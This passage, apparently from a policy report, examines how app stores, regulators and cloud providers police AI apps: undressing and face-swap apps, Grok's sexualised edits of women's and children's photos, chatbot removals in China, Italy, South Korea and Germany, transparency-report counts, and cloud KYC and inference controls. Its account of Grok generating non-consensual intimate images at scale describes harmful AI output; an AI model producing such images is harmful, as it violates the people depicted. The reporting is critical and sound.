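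The city gave the companies 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with their developers. If the companies only removed the 13 listings, developers who kept their accounts could submit the same tools under other names. Apple had removed several of the apps by 18 July, within about two days of the letters, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026).

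The deadline passed in mid-August. There seems to be no public record since then of the city suing or settling with either store, so no court has tested the theory. The city's next known step was a letter Chiu (2026) sent to Meta in September about advertisements on its services involving AI-generated sexual images of children. Chiu may have been satisfied with what the stores did, or may still be preparing a case.

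### Apps built to deceive the reviewer

The face-swapping apps mostly got through review without hiding anything. In early November, researchers exposed a network of apps that hid explicit image and video generators. Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, describes how the apps offered ordinary services, such as pet portraits, language lessons and fitness features, and could switch to the generators only after installation. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that the researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

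The headline figure of more than 400 includes websites, not just apps in the two stores. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

Two weeks earlier, Apple had introduced its new rule against developers who show reviewers one app and users another. Rechsteiner (2026) notes in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that Apple can remove such developers' apps and also expel them from its developer programme. Expulsion is a sensible response to this kind of operation, but it works only if Apple can tell which accounts belong to the same people. A network that runs many apps under different names is already prepared to lose some of them. A reviewer testing a language course has no particular reason to look for an image generator inside it, so stores would have to look for links between developer accounts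 or monitor how apps behave after release.

### Grok and the threat to remove it

The most serious case involved Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X. Around the turn of the year, users discovered that they could ask Grok to alter photographs women had posted, and they had it put the women in bikinis or underwear. Some of the people in the pictures were children. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour at its peak.

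In January, three Democratic US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores, and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups made the same request. Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Apple and Google took no public action. Both apps stayed available in both stores throughout, although they seemed to break rules that the companies had enforced against other apps.

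Apple did privately warn xAI and block an update, as described in the previous section. No similar account of Google's dealings with xAI seems to have come out.

xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but also meant that xAI was charging for it. Later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps in the spring, both rejected requests to undress the women in the test pictures.

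It is hard to tell how much of this Apple caused. Within the same few weeks, regulators could impose fines, a country had already imposed a block, and the publicity was terrible. But Apple's warning was quick and specific, and xAI had to satisfy Apple before it could release its next version. I would guess that the warning mattered more for the standalone Grok app than for X, where people could also use Grok through a web browser.

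The fix also did not cover every route to the model. In the same round of tests, the group found that a small chatbot app on Apple's store, which sent users' pictures to xAI, would produce a topless image on request. Its developer, Masaki Matsushita in Tokyo, said he had used Grok for image generation and "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the moderation settings and kept using Grok. This suggests that at least some of the protection in xAI's own apps was outside the model, so other developers would have to set up their own. Apple could discipline Matsushita's app, but it had no direct control over the service that xAI sold to him.

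Grok was still in both stores in early December, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026). Sherman, a campaign director at UltraViolet, which led the coalition in May, argues that the stores should have removed Grok. Virginia and Oregon have sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over sexualised images made with Grok.

### Small developers and a large one

In January, Apple removed 28 little-known apps soon after receiving a list of them, but gave xAI a private warning and time to fix its product. The contrast is not absolute, as Apple also gave some small developers a warning and a chance to fix their apps, and several large face-swapping apps have stayed in the stores. But there was far less public evidence of abuse against any of the small developers than against Grok, and dozens of them still lost their listings.

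This difference in treatment is defensible. Most people use Grok for other things, and X carries news and political argument, so removing the two apps would have taken away a great deal of lawful use. Removing an app whose home screen offers to take off a woman's clothes takes away much less. Installed copies and the website would also have kept working, so removal would have accomplished less than the senators may have hoped, and the threat of it was probably more useful to Apple than carrying it out.

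Apple's public silence is harder to defend, because people whose photographs Grok had altered had no way of knowing that anyone had objected on their behalf, and other developers could not learn what standard xAI had to meet. It also left Apple free to be lenient with a powerful company without explaining why. A store could keep its negotiations confidential until they end, then publish what it required so that people could at least compare cases.

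### Detection, speed and the money involved

In its defence, Apple says it prohibits undressing apps and removes developers who add such functions after review, a practice it calls a "malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". Google says it does not allow apps that undress people, investigates violations "detected or reported to us", and has suspended apps and restricted search terms. It also says that the International Age Rating Coalition, an outside body, sets the ratings in its store.

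Apple's explanation fits the November network well, but not an app that shows undressing templates on its home screen or a face-swapping app that has accepted nude pictures since its release. Eric Zeng, who co-wrote the face-swap study, gave Indicator a simpler explanation. He said the developers of the underlying models did not design them to prevent this use, and neither the app developers nor the stores take the necessary precautions.

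The stores may be rejecting many undressing apps, but outsiders see only the ones that got through, and neither company has said how many its reviewers reject. Still, the removals in January, April, July, October and November all followed work by a watchdog group, researchers or a prosecutor. Checking for the problem does not look expensive. At the prices Daffalla and colleagues report, buying access to every face-swapping app in their sample that charged for it would have cost less than $1,000, plus the testers' time. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that stores regularly test a sample of image apps this way, and that legislators protect good-faith testers, who need nude test images and may worry about breaking the law.

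App stores remove these apps quickly once someone gives them a list, but the apps can stay available for months before that. Google had removed 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it was reviewing them. The Tech Transparency Project's January study included an iPhone app that rendered a clothed woman fully nude when the user tapped a template. The app had launched in February 2025, so it had been available for most of a year.

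Less is known about what happens after a removal or a warning. When the group retested three of the January apps in the spring, the apps no longer produced nudes, though they still put women in bikinis. This improvement suggests that pressure can change a product whose developer wants to stay in the store. Nobody seems to have tracked how many removed apps came back under new names. Of the 420 listings Daffalla and colleagues collected, 43 disappeared before they could be tested, and the researchers could not tell whether the stores had taken the apps down or the listings had moved.

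Apps that the stores removed during the October study kept working on the teenagers' test phones, so neither company seems to have used its power to disable apps remotely. A developer or its cloud provider could also disable the installed copies, since most of the face-swapping apps that disclose where they process pictures do so on remote servers.

Campaigners often attribute the stores' record to the money they make from these apps. Apple and Google each take a commission of up to 30% on purchases inside apps, so the January apps can have earned them at most about $35 million over their lifetimes, split between two of the world's richest companies. The 135 apps in the October study had total revenue of $3.9 billion, which Sherman mistakenly describes as what Apple and Google made from undressing apps. The stores' share would be at most about $1.2 billion, much of it presumably from ordinary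 photo and video editing.

The commission alone therefore seems too small to explain much, at least for apps that exist mainly to undress people. Cost and delay are more likely reasons. Testing every image app properly would slow review for thousands of legitimate developers, and until recently a store that missed an undressing app risked little more than a bad news story. Such stories do have some effect. Apple announced its October rules three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Senate Democrats have since questioned both companies about the apps and the advertising for them.

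## Government demands to remove chatbots and what transparency reports show

Since 2023, chatbots have disappeared from the Chinese, Italian and South Korean storefronts after governments took action against them. The governments complained mostly about licences and personal data, not dangerous uses of the chatbots. In Italy and South Korea, the store may not have made the decision, because the developer agreed to withdraw its app or said it had done so. Transparency reports, in which companies publish how many government demands they receive or carry out, may not count such withdrawals.

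### ChatGPT-style apps in China

On 1 August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-style services from its Chinese App Store, according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023). Many relied on OpenAI's models, but Apple also removed some domestic products. One removed app, ChatGAi Plus, offered a chatbot, translation and writing help. It had ranked ninth among paid iPhone apps in China, the South China Morning Post reported.

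The legal ground for the removals was that the apps lacked a licence. Since January 2023, China has had rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Apple told developers that such services needed a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A second set of rules, specifically for generative AI, was due to take effect on 15 August.

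It is unclear whether Apple or the Chinese government chose which apps to remove. TechNode quotes a notice in which Apple told developers that it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". But Apple's note to the developer of OpenCat, quoted by Gizmodo, describes the tighter rules and says that, "based on our review", the app was associated with ChatGPT, which lacked the required permits. The notices could both be accurate if the government ordered Apple to enforce the licensing rule and Apple's staff decided which apps counted as associated with ChatGPT.

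These developers lacked a permit for the model they were using, so a better content filter would not have helped them. They could switch to a Chinese model or leave the market. JW Insights' *Multiple AIGC applications are removed from Apple App Store in China*, which relays a report by the news site Pandaily, gives the generative AI rules due to take effect on 15 August as the main reason for the removals. It adds that the apps' data collection and use did not comply well enough, and that they would need some time to return.

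A licensing rule is much easier for a store to enforce than a rule about what a model may output. The reviewer only has to check which model the app uses and whether it has a permit, without testing any prompts. But the store then has to remove any unlicensed app, even a harmless translation tool.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot was at the top of the Italian download charts in late January 2025 when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it used personal data and gave it 20 days to reply. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy in less than 24 hours, according to The Star's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025). Despite the headline's wording, the head of the Garante, Pasquale Stanzione, told the news agency ANSA (2025) that he didn't know if the disappearance "was down to us or not".

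The explanation seems to have come from DeepSeek itself, which told the Garante that it had removed the app from the stores, that it did not operate in Italy and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did not apply to it. The Garante found these answers inadequate. It then stopped the company from processing Italian users' data, according to ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025).

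That order applied to DeepSeek, not to Apple or Google, and it covered far more than downloads. People in Italy who had already installed the app could still use it, at least on the day after it left the stores. The website was also still available on 30 January, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, although DeepSeek was restricting new registrations because of cyberattacks. The withdrawal closed the most visible route to the chatbot but left the company's data processing largely unchanged.

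South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission thought DeepSeek would need considerable time to comply with local privacy law, and recommended that it suspend its service in the meantime. DeepSeek accepted, Fortune (2025) reported, and the app was removed from local app stores at 6 pm on Saturday 15 February 2025. PBS News' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) also describes this as a pause by DeepSeek while it worked with the authorities.

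The suspension covered only new downloads. Existing users and people using the website could still use the chatbot, but the commission asked them not to enter personal information. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that the commission expected the measure to block the app's spread.

DeepSeek returned to the South Korean stores on 28 April. A few days earlier, the commission had announced that the company transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched there, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean but accepted the commission's recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Even so, this removal had a clearer result than Italy's.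 DeepSeek presumably wanted new Korean users, and it could regain access to them by making changes the regulator had specified.

Chart positions show roughly how popular these apps were before they were removed, but not how much use stopped afterwards. A download chart counts new installations, which a removal cuts to zero almost by definition. Measuring the effect would require the number of active users in each country, including on the website, for some weeks before and after the removal.

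### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

In Germany, by contrast, both DeepSeek and the app stores refused to withdraw the chatbot. On 6 May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop sending users' data to China, make the transfers lawful or remove its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under a procedure in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

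The legal argument was about the data transfers, not the chatbot's answers. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data abroad only if the EU has recognised the destination's protections as adequate or the company provides suitable safeguards. The EU has not recognised China's protections as adequate. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that German users' data were safe there.

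A notice of this kind requires a platform to review the complaint promptly, but not to agree with it. *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, says that both companies declined to block the app. The authority planned to use the stores' internal complaint procedure next, and said it might then try out-of-court dispute settlement. There seems to be no public record of how the complaint ended.

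Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether Europe is prepared for Apple and Google to become "quasi-judicial arbiters of complex GDPR disputes". The worry is reasonable, because app reviewers can't inspect servers in China, and a non-binding notice could make an app illegal in one EU country while it stays acceptable in another. But a specialist authority had already investigated and consulted its counterparts in three other German states, so the stores did not have to start from scratch. The authority defends the notice as a pragmatic way to pursue DeepSeek, which has no office in the EU. A formal order against the company, like Italy's, would probably have given the stores a firmer basis for acting.

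### Cases from 2026

The US government has restricted DeepSeek without involving the app stores. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. The order was issued in late July 2026 and became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It also covers services that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models. It does not affect private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen (2026), *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

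Udinmwen also notes that these third-party services will be hard to track. An agency can easily delete an app called DeepSeek, but it may not know which model its supplier's customer service software uses. An app store would have the same problem. Still, an order to its own staff is more precise than a takedown for a government worried mainly about its own data, because the order doesn't affect anyone else's access.

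Australia has set conditions for chatbots instead of banning particular ones. Since 9 March 2026, services including ChatGPT and companion chatbots have had to keep under-18s from receiving pornography, extreme violence and material on self-harm or eating disorders. Breaches carry fines of up to A$49.5 million. A Reuters report published in The Star a week before the deadline, *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026), quotes the online safety regulator, eSafety, as ready to act against "gatekeeper services" if chatbot companies did not comply. App stores must also take appropriate steps to stop under-18s from downloading apps rated R18+, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

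Pressure on the developers had already led one service to withdraw from Australia without any store having to remove it. eSafety sent formal notices to companion chatbot services requiring them to explain how they protected children, and found that none had robust age checks. Character.AI then introduced age checks for Australians, Chai stopped offering free chats with its companions, and Nomi promised further age checks. Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether, according to eSafety.

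Apple removed Talkie, a companion chatbot made by the Chinese company MiniMax, from its App Store in November 2026, though no government is reported to have asked it to. Journalists at Australia's ABC News and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism had collected parents' accounts of sexual and abusive conversations between children and Talkie's characters. Apple removed the app after the journalists asked it for comment. Talkie had 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026).

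Apple removed Talkie worldwide, citing sexual content, whereas a government demand normally affects a single storefront. A few journalists therefore achieved a wider removal from the App Store than any of the regulators above. But the app was still on Google Play that week, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

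### What Apple counts

Apple publishes an annual report on its store. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives a total of 166,899 removed apps and 2,045 removals in response to government demands. The demands came from 21 countries and regions:

| Country or region | Apps removed at government demand, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,213 | 59.3% |
| Vietnam | 335 | 16.4% |
| Mainland China | 196 | 9.6% |
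| South Korea | 108 | 5.3% |
| India | 54 | 2.6% |
| United States | 39 | 1.9% |
| 15 others | 100 | 4.9% |

The two main shares are simple to work out:

government demands as a share of all removals = 2,045 ÷ 166,899 ≈ 1.2%

Russia's share of government demands = 1,213 ÷ 2,045 ≈ 59%

Routine removals make up most of the total, which is the main reason governments look almost irrelevant in the first figure. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. That leaves only about 4,000 removals, and government demands could account for up to half of them.

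They could also account for less, because Apple does not explain how its categories overlap. Its ten most common grounds for removal add up to 166,058. If each app has only one ground, that leaves 841 removals, fewer than the 2,045 government removals. Apple may have filed many of the government removals under one of the ten grounds, or its total may not include apps removed from only one country. The 1.2% figure stays about the same either way.

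Russia's lead in app removals is recent. Apple removed seven apps there in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). The investigative outlet iStories believes that most of the 2025 removals were virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people reach blocked websites. Based on figures in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026), about half of the 190 apps removed from 2022 to 2024 were VPNs. Russia's total, the largest in Apple's report, therefore probably has little to do with chatbots.

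In China, by contrast, removals fell from 1,307 in 2024, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025), to 196 in 2025. Since late 2023, Apple has asked developers for proof of a Chinese government filing before it lists a new app there, so an unlicensed chatbot may never be listed and therefore never be the subject of a removal demand. The drop does not show that China had become more tolerant.

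The American figure consists entirely of 39 ByteDance apps that Apple withdrew in January 2025 under the law aimed at TikTok. They included Gauth, an AI study helper. Apple restored them all on 13 February, but the year's total counts them the same as apps that never returned. One law or regulator can also change the rank of a jurisdiction with a small total.

### Appeals

Developers filed 26,305 appeals against removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, equal to 1.6% of the number of appeals. Apple says this is because most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent. The rate was about as low in 2024. China accounted for 6,978 appeals and 78 restorations that year, though it is unclear from Apple's table whether this refers to Chinese developers or storefronts.

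None of this shows how often anyone successfully challenged a government demand, because Apple does not report those appeals separately. Apple could not simply grant such an appeal if the country's law still required the removal, so the more informative measure is how often a court or government agency overturned a demand. An older, half-yearly series, which includes Apple's *Transparency Report January - June 2021*, defines appeals this way and counts the apps that Apple reinstated as a result. A reader comparing the two series could easily mistake a complaint to Apple for a lawsuit against a regulator.

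Apple runs a separate complaint system for business users in the EU. Developers filed only 48 complaints about removed apps or closed accounts between July 2024 and July 2025, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*. Apple took just under four days on average to handle each.

### What the count leaves out

Apple does not name the apps it removed, and it has no category for AI. A chatbot might appear under productivity, education, entertainment or another category, depending on how its developer classified it. The supplementary data do list the government body behind each demand and the law it cited, so a researcher could look for demands made under a law specific to generative AI. This would miss cases like DeepSeek's, in which the regulator relied on a privacy law that applies to every kind of app.

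Informal requests are a larger gap in transparency reports. In 2025, Australia's eSafety warned the company behind OmeTV, a video chat service that pairs strangers at random, that predators were using it to groom children. It also wrote to Apple and Google to remind them of their duties. Both then removed OmeTV from their Australian stores, according to eSafety. OmeTV is not an AI app, but the same method would work on a chatbot. Apple's list of government demands for that year does not include Australia. Apple may have treated the letter as information about a breach of its own rules. That reading is defensible, but it means the public can't see from the report that a regulator was involved.

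Apple's headline figure counts removals, so it also omits refused demands. Germany is therefore absent from the 2025 list, even though its best-known demand concerned one of the world's most popular chatbots. Readers can't tell from a count of removals whether a company resisted many demands or received none.

Apple also rejects apps before they reach the store, and it turned down 2,093,244 submissions in 2025. It cited the legal section of its guidelines in 495,673 of those rejections, about 240 times the number of removals at government demand. That section also covers ordinary matters such as privacy and copyright, and a developer can submit the same app several times, so most of these rejections probably have nothing to do with censorship. Apple doesn't say how many of them enforced a particular country's law. A government that requires a licence for listing can keep a whole class of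 chatbots out of the store without any takedowns.

The last important omission from transparency reports is apps that developers withdraw themselves. DeepSeek withdrew from Italy and Chub AI from Australia after a regulator asked questions and before any public order to a store. Italy is not on Apple's 2025 list, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it removed the app itself. The report lists 108 removals for South Korea but doesn't show whether DeepSeek was one of them.

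### Google, the cloud providers and Nvidia

Google's figures are hard to compare with Apple's. Google reports government requests to remove content from all its services, including Search, YouTube and Google Play, and it counts requests separately from the items they name. Meduza reports that Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, sent Google 801 demands in 2025. One demand can name several apps, and Google may refuse it, so the number of apps removed could be higher than 801 or far lower.

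Dividing that number by all removals from Google Play would be equally misleading. Surfshark, a company that sells VPNs, reports in *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026) that Google deleted over 2 million apps in 2025 for breaking its rules. That is more than ten times Apple's total and roughly half of what Google removed the year before. This drop suggests that the total depends mostly on how Google handles spam and low-quality apps, so a government's share of it would double or halve even if the government did nothing differently.

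The large cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google all report how often governments ask for information about customers, and each gives some separate figures for its cloud or business customers. In Farrell and Newman's terms, these reports document the power to obtain information from a hub, not the power to cut someone off. Microsoft also reports government requests to remove content, but mainly from services such as its search engine, Bing. A government demand that a cloud provider stop running a chatbot would not fit neatly into either kind of report.

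The usual kind of transparency report would make little sense for Nvidia, because a chip vendor has no listing to take down and normally no conversations to hand over. The nearest equivalent would be a count of the sales it refused or cancelled because of a government's rules. Nvidia's financial filings give some of this information. In April 2025, for example, it told investors that it needed a US licence to sell its H20 chip to China and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result. But a company has to tell investors about a government rule only when the sums are large enough to matter to them, so the filings would not show a small AI developer that can't buy chips.

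### Checking from outside

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by checking the stores themselves. GreatFire, a group that monitors internet censorship in China, runs a project called AppleCensorship that checks whether a given app is available in each of Apple's storefronts. Unlike Apple's report, it identifies individual apps and the places where people can't get them. It also picks up withdrawals by developers and removals after informal pressure. However, it can't determine from a search alone why an app is missing. A government may have banned the app, Apple may have enforced its own rules, or the developer may never have launched it there.

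Online platforms, including Apple's and Google's app stores, must send a short statement of reasons to the EU's database of moderation decisions when they restrict content in the EU. The statement gives the legal or contractual ground, the countries affected and whether the decision followed an outside notice, but it doesn't have to name the app. The database records only restrictions, so it would have no entry for Apple's and Google's refusals to block DeepSeek or for DeepSeek's own departure from the Italian stores.

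The table shows roughly what each kind of record should capture, based on how each one works and not on a search of the monitoring data or the EU database.

| Case | Apple's count of government demands | Storefront monitoring | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style apps, China, 2023 | Probably included | Visible | Outside its scope |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Not included | Visible | No entry if DeepSeek withdrew the app |
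| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Unclear | Visible | Outside its scope |
| DeepSeek, Germany, 2025 | Not included | Nothing to see, as the app stayed | No entry for a refusal |
| OmeTV, Australia, 2025 | Not included | Visible | Outside its scope |
| Talkie, worldwide, 2026 | Should not be included | Visible | Should have an entry |

Storefront monitoring works best here, but only if someone was checking the app before it disappeared. That is likely for DeepSeek and much less likely for one of the hundred small apps that Apple removed in China on a single day. A dated public list of removals, with the app's name, the country and the legal ground, would solve most of the problem. Apple already has to know all three to carry out a demand. Listing undressing apps might help people find them, which is a reason to withhold some names, but that reason hardly applies to a chatbot that a regulator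 has publicly accused of mishandling data.

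## What cloud providers can see and switch off

In an emergency, cloud providers are more powerful intermediaries than app stores because they can stop a chatbot they host from answering, whereas an app store can stop people from installing it. To switch off only the source of the trouble, cloud providers have to know which machine or account is responsible. How much they can see depends on which of three services the customer has bought.

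### Rented machines, hosted models and finished applications

In the most basic service, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computers with AI chips and installs its own software on them, including the model. With a hosted model, the provider runs the model and the customer's software sends it text through an application programming interface (API). Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI offer models from several developers this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own. A finished application, such as Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini app, comes with the model, its instructions and the user accounts already in place.

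| Service | What the provider normally sees | What it normally doesn't see | Narrowest thing it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine | Customer's identity and payments, chip hours, power use, network traffic | The model, the code, the prompts and the customer's own users | One machine |
| Hosted model | The same customer details, the model used, the amount of text, and the prompts and answers as it processes them | Who is typing, if the customer runs its own app | One API key |
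| Finished application | The user's account, conversations, files and any actions the AI takes | What the user does with the answer elsewhere | One user or feature |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and interviews with providers to establish what cloud providers know about their customers. A provider has names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, though a determined customer can fake much of this. Chip hours are much harder to fake because the provider measures them itself for billing. It also measures power use and the traffic between machines to keep the service running properly. It does not normally look at the customer's code or data, and its contract allows it to do so only with the customer's permission, to maintain the service, or when the law requires it.

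Chip hours alone can reveal the scale of a deployment:

operations available = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

A hypothetical customer runs 1,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 10% of capacity, for a total of about 10¹⁷ operations per second. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so these chips could produce about 500,000 tokens per second. If each AI agent writes 50 tokens per second, the customer could be running up to 10,000 agents at once. The provider can calculate this limit without reading any of the agents' text, but it can't tell from the total whether they are booking flights or writing ransomware.

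Other measurements help distinguish training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the internet, while a chatbot service constantly receives requests and sends answers. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy, using measurements from a research computing centre. They warn that commercial clouds are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose 100 of a cloud's 10,000 large jobs are the kind a regulator wants to find. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would find 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so about five out of six reports would be false alarms.

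Confidential computing can hide a customer's work from the cloud provider. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and protects it from the machine's owner while the program runs. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel support this. The provider can still count chip hours and cut the power. The same technology could let a customer prove one fact, such as which safety test it ran on a model, without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues say nobody has fully validated this in commercial use.

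A provider has to process the prompts sent to a hosted model, so how much it can check later depends mostly on how long it keeps the text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) collected the documentation of four large providers in May 2026. OpenAI kept logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, but approved customers could have their content excluded or have no data retained. Google's Vertex AI had a standard retention period of 90 days, and 60 days for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's. Google also checked images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters.

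The provider of a finished application can usually see the most, because it runs the user accounts as well as the model. It can suspend one person or turn off one feature, such as photo editing, and leave everything else running. But some companies choose to see less. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle some of the iPhone's AI requests, so that its staff can't read them. This protects users from a curious employee or a government demand for records, but it also means Apple has no log to search when someone reports abuse.

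### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries in regulating the most advanced AI, and described four roles for them. As securers, providers would protect models from theft with guards, access controls and network defences. As record keepers, they would keep enough information to link heavy computing use to a real customer and, after an accident, to reconstruct what happened. As verifiers, they would check who customers are and whether their computing use matches what they declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

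They compare this with airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and with banks, which look for suspicious transactions. Providers already do some of this for their own purposes, but actively examining customers' activity as verifiers would be new work. For example, if a developer said it was training several small models but its chips behaved as if they were training one large model, the provider would ask for an explanation and might report the discrepancy.

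Verification and enforcement need not go together. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence it could not have gathered itself, or report a violation and leave the penalty to a regulator. It could also slow a customer's service or stop one job while someone investigates.

The proposal is strongest where it relies on what providers already do. Heim and colleagues rate keeping records and suspending accounts as highly feasible. They rate current security as good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers working for a state. They conclude that a provider renting out machines can suspend a customer's account but can't switch off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

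This last limitation weakens the comparison with banks. A bank sees the amount and recipient of each payment and can block just that one, whereas a cloud provider renting out machines sees something closer to the total volume of data its customer sends. The provider can isolate a machine, as providers do when they receive reports of spam or hacking, but only if someone else supplies the machine's address.

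Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the new records and that developers could move to countries with looser rules. They answer the privacy objection by limiting the scheme to the few companies that use computing on the scale of frontier AI, so it does not cover private individuals. This answer works for training but is less convincing for inference, where the interesting records are about what ordinary people ask.

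### Know-your-customer checks and the stalled US rule

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those banks carry out, for anyone who buys more than a certain amount of AI computing. The government would set this threshold in total operations, which providers can calculate from chip hours, and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would have to keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched high-risk profiles. The Commerce Department would need staff who could run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt similar rules.

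Their main argument is that renting out computing leaves the seller in control. An exporter can't take back a chip after it arrives or decide how it is used, but a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they expected to push those customers towards clouds the United States could not observe.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, which matters because a training threshold misses most deployed systems. The US government's threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 60,000 H100s running at 34% of capacity for 90 days, although the formula above gives nearer 38,000 chips. Few customers come close to either number. The hypothetical customer with 10,000 agents would need more than 30 years to use that much computing.

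On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule with some of the same features. According to the National Law Review, it had three aims: to make US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities, to let the department restrict access for particular foreign customers or countries, and to make providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that the department could grant exemptions.

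The identity checks were much broader than Egan and Heim's, because they applied to every foreign customer, however little computing it bought. Heim and colleagues note that critics thought this would do little against cyberattacks and would harm privacy and American companies' competitiveness. But the rule was narrower in other respects. It did not cover domestic customers, and its power to cut people off was aimed at malicious cyber activity, so it gave no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. It probably would not have covered a company that only bought access to a hosted model either, since IaaS means machines on which customers run software they choose.

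Business groups objected during the consultation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks. This has some merit, because criminals can steal a legitimate customer's account, which no check at sign-up would catch. But investigators may not learn from abuse monitoring alone who was behind an account that the provider has closed. The Chamber also asked the department to separate the identity checks from the AI reporting, because they came from different executive orders.

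The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule has followed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021. A presidential notice in the Federal Register in March 2026 still listed that order among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. The department could therefore probably still finish the identity checks, but it would need a new basis for the AI reports.

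The Commerce Department seems to have neither finalised nor withdrawn its proposal to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still gives its status as "processing consultation", and the entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as not enacted. There seems to be no public record of a withdrawal. American clouds therefore have no general duty under this proposal to verify who rents their chips. However, the remote-access export rule of November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives data centres a separate reason to find out where large customers have their headquarters.

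### Which controls on inference already exist

Ansari's paper lists twenty mechanisms a regulator could use to govern the running of models instead of their training. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring evidence is true, and seven enforce limits. They range from counting the tokens in each request to suspending a running service.

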